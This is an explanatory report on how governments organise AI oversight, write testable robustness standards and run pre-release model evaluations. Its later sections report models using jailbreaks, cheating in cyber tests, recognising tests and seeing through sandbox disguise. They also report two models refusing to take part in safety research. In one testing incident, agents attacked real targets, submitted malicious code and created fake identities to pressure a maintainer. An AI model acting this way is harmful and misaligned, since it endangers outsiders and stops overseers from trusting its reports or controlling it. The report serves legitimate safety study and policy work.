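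The Cyberspace Administration of China shares the work with several ministries. Six other bodies signed the 2023 generative AI rules with it, including the three ministries that matter most for safety. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and organises its technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and oversees ethics reviews, although it lost several functions in a 2023 reorganisation. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, investigates cybercrime and enforces network security rules.

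Under this arrangement, companies know which agency they must satisfy before they launch a chatbot. The lead agency built its experience policing online content, so its checks are likely to be most thorough in that area. But its interests have widened. In 2024, a standards committee under its guidance published a safety framework that includes the risk of people losing control of AI.

Japan's AI law of May 2025 created an AI Strategic Headquarters in the Cabinet. The prime minister heads it and every minister is a member, so no ministry can plausibly deny responsibility for AI. The headquarters drafted a national plan, which the Cabinet adopted in December 2025. Ministries still write guidance for their own industries. The law allows the government to investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to advise the companies involved, but it sets no fines, so the government relies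 on companies to follow its advice. This may work better in Japan, where firms generally take official guidance seriously, than elsewhere.

South Korea divides the lead between two bodies. The president chairs the National AI Strategy Committee, which settles national policy and coordinates the ministries. The Ministry of Science and ICT drafts the basic plan every three years and applies the country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. It can investigate and fine companies. The ministry is also responsible for making South Korea a leading AI power. The committee could in principle correct the ministry if it favoured growth too much, but the president has set the same goal.

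India has chosen to coordinate its ministries and regulators without a new law. Its IT ministry's November 2025 guidelines propose an AI Governance Group to bring them together, a committee of experts to advise the group, and a safety institute for technical work. Regulators would keep their own fields, so the central bank would still deal with a bank whose AI model unfairly refuses loans. This arrangement is cheap and quick to set up, and it avoids a fight over powers. But the guidelines are not binding, so a regulator that disagrees with the group can carry on as before.

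### Britain moves its institute to the centre

The UK's AI Security Institute has been part of the Cabinet Office since the government's 2026 reorganisation. It began as a team within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also had the task of attracting AI companies to Britain.

The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and coordinates the work of other departments. It also houses the staff of the National Security Council and organises the government's response to major emergencies. The institute's researchers now work for the same department as the officials who would have to act if a model caused a crisis, and they are further from those whose job is to attract investment. The Cabinet Office and the institute were among the bodies that jointly issued October's security measures, which suggests that they are already working together.

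The move gave the institute no new power over developers, and the Cabinet Office is not a regulator. Sector regulators still enforce their own laws. A hospital worried about a diagnostic tool would go to the medicines regulator, while the institute would examine the general-purpose model underlying the tool if the developer allowed it. Britain therefore has a strong centre for catastrophic risks but no single lead for other AI risks.

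### Should one body oversee AI?

Scholars who favour a single body argue that the same model can write a medical letter, advise on a loan and find a flaw in a power station's software, so a regulator that sees only one of these uses can't judge the model as a whole. This is hard to dispute for frontier models, but it is a much weaker reason to move a single-purpose system such as Tesla's away from the car regulator.

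Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a specialist US agency that could keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe, much as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Supporters of such an agency also argue that expertise is scarce. If ten agencies each hire two people who understand frontier models, none of them has a team that can test one. IFP's figures support this argument. It estimated that the US testing centre, which had about $15 million, needed at least $84 million a year to do all its work. But a government can pool its experts without pooling its legal powers. A shared laboratory could test models for every regulator and leave each one to make its own decisions.

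Another argument for a single body is that it makes blame easier to assign. When several agencies share a job, each can assume that another is doing it, and companies can take their case to whichever is friendliest. The confusion over Mythos supports this argument. But with a single body, a company that wants weaker rules has to win over only one agency, and a president who wants them has to replace only one director.

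Opponents of centralisation also defend overlap. Landau (1969), in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, argued that some duplication can make a government more reliable than any of its parts, just as a spare engine makes an aircraft more reliable. In April 2026 the NSA and the testing centre could both examine Mythos when CISA could not. If CISA had been the only agency in charge of AI, the whole government might have had no access to the model. But overlap protects the public only if agencies share what they learn, which an intelligence agency may not be free to do.

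*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines the same choice for international bodies. It finds that a central institution can have more political weight and avoid duplicated effort, but is slow to set up and may be too brittle to adapt when the technology changes. Both worries apply within a country. When the United States created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it merged all or part of 22 agencies, and federal auditors kept the department's management on their list of high-risk programmes for more than a decade. An AI agency would be far smaller, but frontier models change so fast that even two years of reorganisation would be a serious delay.

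The case for one body is therefore strongest for testing general-purpose models and for taking charge in an emergency, where officials need complete information quickly. It is weakest for cars, medicines and loans, where existing regulators already have the relevant knowledge and legal authority. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) recommends ways to coordinate agencies that a government does not want to merge, such as duties to consult and written agreements on who does what. Such an agreement could have required Commerce's testers to pass their findings on Mythos to CISA within days, if Commerce's agreement with Anthropic allowed it.

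## Turning safety and robustness into requirements that can be checked

Even a lead body with clear authority can't enforce a phrase such as "safe and robust". An inspector needs something closer to a braking test for cars, with a stated speed, road surface and maximum stopping distance. Turning the aim into a test takes several steps, and different institutions are often responsible for them.

Suppose an airport wants software that looks for knives in X-ray images of luggage. Officials first name the hazard, a knife reaching the cabin. They then set an acceptable level of risk, such as missing no more than two knives in 100. This is partly a political judgement, because a stricter level brings more false alarms and longer queues. Next, specialists choose a measure. Overall accuracy would be a poor choice because, if one bag in 100 contains a knife, software that never raises an alarm is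 right 99% of the time. A standards committee writes down the measure and the test conditions precisely enough for two laboratories to get the same result. Finally, someone decides who runs the test and signs the certificate.

The table shows who does these jobs for three kinds of product. In EU law, the provider is the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. TC260 is China's national standards committee for cybersecurity.

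| Step | High-risk AI system in the EU | AI diagnostic device in the US | Public chatbot in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the hazard | Legislators in broad terms, then the provider in detail | The manufacturer | The Cyberspace Administration and TC260 |
| Set the level and choose the measure | The provider, until European standards arrive | The manufacturer proposes and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts or refuses | TC260 |
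| Write the standard | CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies | Mostly private standards bodies; the FDA decides which standards to recognise | TC260 |
| Certify | Often the provider itself | The FDA | The company or an assessor it hires, before registration with the regulator |

### What a score of 98% leaves out

Suppose the luggage software correctly classifies 98% of a set of clean images. A laboratory then rotates the bags in some images and adds the grainy noise of a worn scanner to others. The software correctly classifies 71% of these altered images.

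Both figures are correct, and a vendor asked only for "robust" software could pick the alterations its software handles best. If half the altered images are rotated and half are noisy, a score of 71% could mean 95% on the rotated bags and 47% on the noisy ones. The airport would want to know this before it put off replacing an old scanner. A usable requirement therefore specifies each alteration and its strength, and sets a minimum score for each.

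The choice of test images matters too. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, and the two can differ.

If the vendor improves the software and it then finds the knife in all 300 new test images, it could still miss some knives. Software that misses 1% of knives has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300 tests, so the laboratory can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this limit. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a million takes three million.

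This calculation assumes that the test images are a random sample of what the scanner will see, but smugglers choose how to pack. If the software fails on only one packing arrangement in 1,000, there is roughly a 74% chance that 300 random tests will not include it. A smuggler who finds that arrangement can use it every time and tell others about it, so the failure rate for their bags is close to 100%.

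Robustness against an adversary is better measured by how much work it takes to find a failure. CAISI, the US testing centre, has built a system that does this for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The system tries many attacks, varies the most successful ones, and records how much effort it needs to exploit each model. In a presentation on this work, NIST (2026) warned that security benchmarks "often overestimate models' robustness against adaptive attackers". This measure still depends on the skill of the simulated attacker, so a model that resists current attacks may fail against later ones.

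### What Article 15 demands

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate their system is and how they measured it. A hospital or employer can then at least compare products whose providers used the same measure.

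For robustness, a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by having a backup. The article also covers systems that keep learning after sale. If a hiring tool's rankings influence managers' decisions and the tool then learns from those decisions, it might become steadily more biased. Providers must eliminate or reduce this kind of feedback loop as far as possible.

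For cybersecurity, systems must withstand outsiders who try to change how they behave. Providers must consider attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, and adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err. Under the article, a worn scanner is therefore a robustness problem and a smuggler trying to fool the system is a cybersecurity problem, though engineers often use "robustness" for both.

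Article 15 sets no minimum score. Legislators had good reason to leave one out, since a single number would make little sense for both a hiring tool and the controls of a water plant. But providers must make the first judgement about what is "appropriate", and "as resilient as possible" has no obvious limit, since almost any system could be made more resilient at greater cost. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings both in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. The law requires the Commission to encourage better benchmarks and ways of measuring, but providers have to wait for standards to supply most of the missing detail.

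### Why the European standards are late

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested to support a law. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations made up of national standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards for the AI Act. The public can comment on each draft, and the national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. The Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Other providers may still sell their systems, but they must show compliance another way.

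The European Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, and originally wanted them by April 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission revised the request in 2025 to match the final law.

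The Commission judged the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management because it rests on a different idea of risk, although using an existing standard would have saved time. ISO and IEC, the main global standards bodies, had published it in 2023 as a standard for how organisations manage AI. ISO standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage the risks to its own business very well and still harm the people its system judges.

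In October 2025 the standards bodies took exceptional measures to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a standard could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

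One standard, EN 18286, is now fully in place. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its controls and documentation over a system's life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. The standard helps providers show that they meet Article 17, which concerns their management systems, but gives them no presumption that they meet Article 15.

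The standards for Article 15 are further behind. The draft on cybersecurity was open for public comment from May to July 2026. According to the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, it should give inspectors "objective criteria" for deciding whether a defence is adequate. The committee originally planned to cover robustness and accuracy in one document but has since given each its own part. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of the robustness project and lists no draft.

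The cybersecurity project took about 18 months to reach public comment. At that pace, the robustness draft would reach that stage in February 2028, two months after Article 15 starts to apply to the first high-risk systems. The work may go faster, because the committee can reuse earlier work on the combined document. But the EU has already postponed these duties once. Legislators cited the "delayed preparation of standards" in the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

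Until the standards arrive, providers have to rely on guidance. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written a non-binding guide to robustness for this period. The guide refers readers to a forthcoming standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, but the July 2026 list in *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, gives that standard's subject as transparency. The Commission could also write its own "common specifications" under the Act, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so unless the finished standards proved inadequate.

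### Voluntary guidance in the United States

NIST and CAISI publish voluntary guidance. The best known is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which helps organisations identify, measure and manage the risks of their systems. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Such guidance can change quickly because no legislature has to vote on it.

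Newer documents deal with measurement, including how to run reproducible automated benchmarks, analyse the results statistically, and monitor systems after release. An earlier draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. Most of this advice covers how to test well but not what result would be good enough. That is reasonable for an agency of scientists, but someone else then has to set the acceptable level.

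CAISSI's draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence") is the most relevant document for severe harm. It covers how to measure uplift, the extra help that a model gives a user. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. Uplift studies can also measure benefits, and in 2025 the centre was planning some on productivity.

A typical uplift study compares people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Suppose 12 of 40 novices with the model complete a difficult laboratory task, against 6 of 40 without it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but with groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 33 points. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they test harmless tasks that require similar skills. An official who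 sets a limit on uplift has to decide how to treat the uncertainty from both the small groups and the substitute tasks.

Texas's 2025 AI law gives NIST's framework some legal force by offering a defence to companies that substantially comply with the framework. NIST is also preparing "zero drafts", early texts on testing and documentation that its staff will hand to private standards bodies. This should save those bodies time, and it gives the American government an early say in what they write.

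### Numbers in China, processes at ISO

China has published the most exact requirements for chatbots. In February 2024 the standards committee TC260 issued basic security requirements for generative AI services, which became the basis of a national standard in force since November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including discrimination and content that violates "core socialist values". A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When human reviewers check the chatbot's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer.

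An inspector can check these requirements easily, and the limit on unnecessary refusals stops companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. However, a 90% pass rate allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for rude remarks but would be far too lax for instructions that help someone make a nerve agent.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, covers more severe dangers, such as misuse of AI for weapons and loss of human control. It lists countermeasures for different types of risk, but it is guidance and sets no comparable pass marks. China's requirements are therefore much more precise for content than for catastrophic risks.

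International standards are voluntary too, and many deal with process. The ISO/IEC committee on AI had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more. An auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001 checks that it has a working system for managing AI. A customer can learn very little from the certificate about whether a particular product would score 98% or 71%.

Another series, ISO/IEC 24029, covers the robustness of neural networks, the type of software behind most modern AI. Its second part describes formal methods, which can prove mathematically that no alteration to an input within a stated range will change a network's answer. Such a proof holds even against someone deliberately trying to fool the network, as long as their alterations stay within that range. These methods have worked mainly on networks far smaller than a frontier model. A draft third part covers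 statistical methods, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* recommends for exploring a wide range of inputs and for reinforcing other kinds of assessment.

### Medical devices and banks

Some older regulators already turn general aims into numbers. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. Its trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites (Abràmoff et al., 2018). The researchers decided in advance that the software had to detect more than 85% of the people with the eye disease and correctly give a negative result to more than 82.5% of those without it. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7% respectively.

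This case included all five steps. The hazard was untreated eye disease, the levels and measures were clear, the trial followed a written plan, and a public agency made the decision. But most AI devices in the United States face a lighter test, because their makers need only show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Updates are also difficult to regulate, because a new version may behave differently from the one in the trial. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes, so that a manufacturer can update its software within agreed limits.

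Bank supervisors have long worried about faulty models, most of them much simpler than modern AI. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator told banks to have their models validated by people who had not built them and had enough standing to challenge the results.

Supervisors also have a numerical test for trading risk, introduced in 1996 by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. A bank's model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100, so if the model is good, losses should exceed the estimate on two or three of 250 trading days. Up to four such days raise no concern. If there are five to nine, supervisors can require the bank to hold more capital, and if there are ten or more, they presume that the model is flawed.

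This test works because every trading day produces a new result, and a single miss is rarely a disaster. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan may wait years to learn which borrowers default, and it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

### Who writes the standards

Critics object that companies are writing the rules for their own products. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants in JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). In *Bias baked in* (2025), the group argued that these participants were settling questions of fundamental rights behind closed doors.

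The Commission replied that the work needs people with technical and industrial experience, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half the experts. This seems to conflict with the campaigners' count, unless some of the people they counted as consultants called themselves independent. Outsiders can't easily tell which count is right, because the committee's membership list does not give professional affiliations and a code of conduct discourages participants from revealing who else took part.

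Industry does not control every part of the process. An organisation representing small businesses leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the consumer body ANEC contributed to that standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Seven Commission officials observe the committee but cannot vote. The Commission can refuse to endorse a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one after it is published in the Official Journal.

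These checks come late, though. The Commission can't rewrite the technical content, and rejecting a standard would mean further delay, so it has a strong incentive to accept an imperfect text. Drafting also takes years of meetings, and a large company can send staff to them more easily than a charity can.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into the process on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports no maladministration and finds that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The robustness standard would be a good place to start, because its drafters could still disclose their employers before deciding what counts as robust.

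## Testing models before release

Technical standards take years to write, but developers release new frontier models every few months. Some governments have therefore set up institutes to examine the models directly, before release if possible. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US centre CAISI are the best known, but neither can order a developer to hand over a model.

### The steps of a test

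A test usually starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer on what the testers will receive, how they must protect it and who may see the results. The institute needs the developer's consent, except for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It normally has to wait until these models are released before testing them. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which the US centre published under its earlier name, staff downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on the centre's own servers. The assessment is dated 8 July, three weeks after the model came out.

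The kind of access testers get affects what they can measure. The developer of a public chatbot trains the model to refuse some requests and also runs separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous questions and answers. If a tester asks the chatbot for help with a cyberattack and gets nothing useful, the model may lack the skill or a safeguard may have stopped it from helping. Developers therefore give some testers a version with the classifiers switched off. The US centre used such versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to measure what the models could do. It tested the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to measure how well the safeguards worked.

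Internal documents also help outside testers. A developer's own test results can show them which dangers its staff already worry about, and a description of the training can explain a model's odd behaviour. How much a developer shares depends largely on trust, because the institute may receive a more dangerous version of the model than any customer has.

The institute then chooses which risks to test, limited by its mandate and the skills of its staff. A team without a biologist can't judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. A model can pass every test and still be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to examine.

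In the simplest tests, software gives the model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. Tests of agents take longer. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into over many steps without human help. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but they give only a rough idea of how often. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

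Test results depend on the tester's budget and on small details of the set-up. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing changes how capable an agent appears and how difficult a task it can solve, so a test run on a small budget can make a strong model look weak. Instructions also matter. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics when the US centre left out a prompt written by the model's developer, Z.ai.

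Staff then report their findings to the developer. Because the findings have no legal force, reporting them is the main way a test makes a model safer. If the testers find a prompt that defeats the safeguards, engineers can fix the weakness before customers use the model. This works only if the findings come early enough and the developer is willing to act on them.

The last step is deciding whether to publish the results. That depends on what the agreement keeps confidential, whether the details would help attackers, and whether officials want the public to read the results.

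### The British and American testers

| | AISI, United Kingdom | CAISSI, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Risks it tests for | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, loss of control, weak safeguards, persuasion | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, security flaws and hidden backdoors in foreign models |
| Arrangements with developers | Voluntary collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft | Voluntary agreements with the main US developers, the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 |
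| What it has published | Results for named models, a report on trends, research papers and free testing software | Assessments of Chinese models, testing guidance and a few joint reports with AISI |

The largest difference is in tests of how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that these are harder than tests of ability because the tester has to find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, as well as whether it could. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four frontier models work as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. They confirmed no attempts, although two of Anthropic's models often refused to take part in the research. One of the two was a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, which the institute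 could study only with Anthropic's help.

CAISI's work is narrower and more closely tied to the government's needs. NIST limits the centre to unclassified evaluations, and other agencies handle the classified ones. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, the centre also supports the evaluation of models for USAi, a federal AI platform.

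The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and had published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 by the end of that year. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found them weaker than those of the leading closed US models. The partnership has therefore outlasted a change of government in both countries, though testing a model that anyone can download requires less of the partnership than testing a secret one.

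### What three assessments found

The US centre, CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026. It ran nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields: cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Staff chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, so they could not pick the ones on which the model did badly. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which makes it less likely that a developer had trained its model on the answers.

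To combine the scores, the centre used a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On the centre's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. With this 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

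The centre concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, but by DeepSeek's own figures it matched models only two months old. The table, with scores from the later GLM-5.2 assessment, suggests how both estimates could look right.

| Benchmark (score in %) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest, public | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100 |
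| Fixing faults in real software, public | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 |

All three models score near the top on the mathematics contest, so it is of little use for comparing them. In software engineering, the gap grows from a few points on the public benchmark to more than 30 on the private one. Part of the increase may come from public tasks leaking into training data, but the private benchmark is also harder, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two causes.

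GLM-5.2, which the centre judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, performed about as well as a US model from six months earlier, and in cyber skills it matched one from four months earlier. AISI found that recent open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate is more credible because two institutes using different tests reached similar figures. It gives governments a rough idea of how long they have after a closed model gains a dangerous skill before a freely available model has it too.

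The GLM-5.2 assessment also covered safeguards. Staff gave the model 30 openly malicious cyber requests, first on their own and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a refusal. The model refused most of the requests both times. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked for working attacks on known flaws in browser software without stating a bad purpose. Since users can also remove an open-weight model's refusals, the centre treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

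CAISI's findings on cost suggest that it does not set out to make foreign competitors look bad, although its orders to watch them might tempt it to. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on cost as well as performance, but in 2026 it reported that the new model was cheaper than the closest US equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

Britain's broadest publication is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests. It gives averages over time, which are more useful for planning defences than any one model's score. Models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Safeguards also improved. According to the UK government summary, the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several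 hours. Testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The report is still the latest edition, but its cyber figures are already out of date, because within five months a model had completed both of the institute's cyber ranges.

### Other national institutes

South Korea and Singapore have their own institutes that test models. South Korea's, founded in 2024 inside a state electronics research centre, has examined a language model from the Korean company Kakao. Singapore's is part of a university and has helped lead joint exercises where several countries run the same tests, including in languages that American developers tend to neglect. Neither institute has a record of testing unreleased frontier models comparable to AISI's, but a small institute can still discover, for example, that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Malay.

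Japan's institute, also founded in 2024, does some testing in these exercises, but it mostly coordinates between ministries and writes guides that companies can use to test their own systems. Australia's institute started work in 2026 inside the industry department, and testing is one of its tasks. In May it agreed with AISI to collaborate on good practice in evaluation and share research findings, so it should not have to invent every method itself.

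France's national institute, created in 2025 without its own laboratories, coordinates testing by existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory. Canada's institute mainly funds and directs research, partly through the research organisation CIFAR. India's institute is a hub that supports universities and other partners in projects such as detecting deepfakes and reducing bias.

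A country's "AI safety institute" could therefore be a laboratory or a small office that awards grants. For a government without its own developers, funding research may well be the better use of a modest budget, since the largest American companies have little reason to send an unreleased model to ten governments. But such a government then relies on what the British and American testers choose to share.

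### Too little time and too few readers

Developers race each other to release, so testers, including companies' own, seldom have as long as they would like. Before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of whether the model behaved as intended. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff used the model for long tasks and monitored it. The think tank still considers pre-release testing necessary but would put more weight on gradual release and continuous monitoring.

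A developer may also change the model after the test. AISI examined one version of Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the version that completed the second cyber range arrived a month later. A result therefore applies to one version with one set of tools, and an official who relies on it needs to know whether customers are getting the same version and tools.

Even a thorough test is of little use to people who never see the results. By December 2025 AISI had evaluated more than 30 models, but it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mostly shared results within government and with companies. There are good reasons to withhold some details, such as a working jailbreak or trade secrets, but if everything stays private, outsiders can't tell whether a developer released a model despite a warning. The American list of full assessments is also biased,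 because it consists mostly of Chinese open-weight models, whose developers had no agreement with the centre that could restrict publication. US closed models appear largely as points of comparison.

### Models that cheat or recognise a test

A test score means little if the model got it by cheating. In a cyber exercise, an agent might look up the answer or attack the scoring system instead of breaking into the simulated network. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model in its analysis had tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, so the institute suspected that training methods matter more than ability. One attempt could have damaged or exposed AISI's own systems if engineers had not built them securely.

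Another problem is that a model might behave better than it would with real users if it detects that it is being tested. Hiding the test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI placed an agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment, and tried to disguise where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

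Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse. AISI found in July that a model that decides its victims are imaginary may do things it would avoid if it thought they were real, and that it may be wrong about whether they are real.

### A test that reached real people

The test was routine. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. Staff had switched off the developers' classifiers and given agents internet access so that they could download tools. Both were common practice at the time.

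According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it, with no technical barrier as a backup.

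The behaviour started on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself. AISI told the affected software platform and published its account on 4 August.

The institute gave several causes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because they assumed that models trained to behave well would not need telling. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". A week earlier, it had published its finding that models regularly cheat in cyber tests, so it had some warning that agents would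 try unintended routes.

Anthropic first responded cautiously, calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), was franker about the model, reporting unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

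AISI published its own follow-up on the same day in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model claims in its reasoning that nothing is real. AISI (2026) also found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often mentioned being in a test, so it is unclear how much better they would behave outside one.

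Outside experts mostly blamed the lack of monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that missing monitoring was the common failure in a series of incidents at different organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and approved of the disclosure, but agreed that dedicated monitoring should have been running. Companies had made comparable mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber tests built by one outside partner. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

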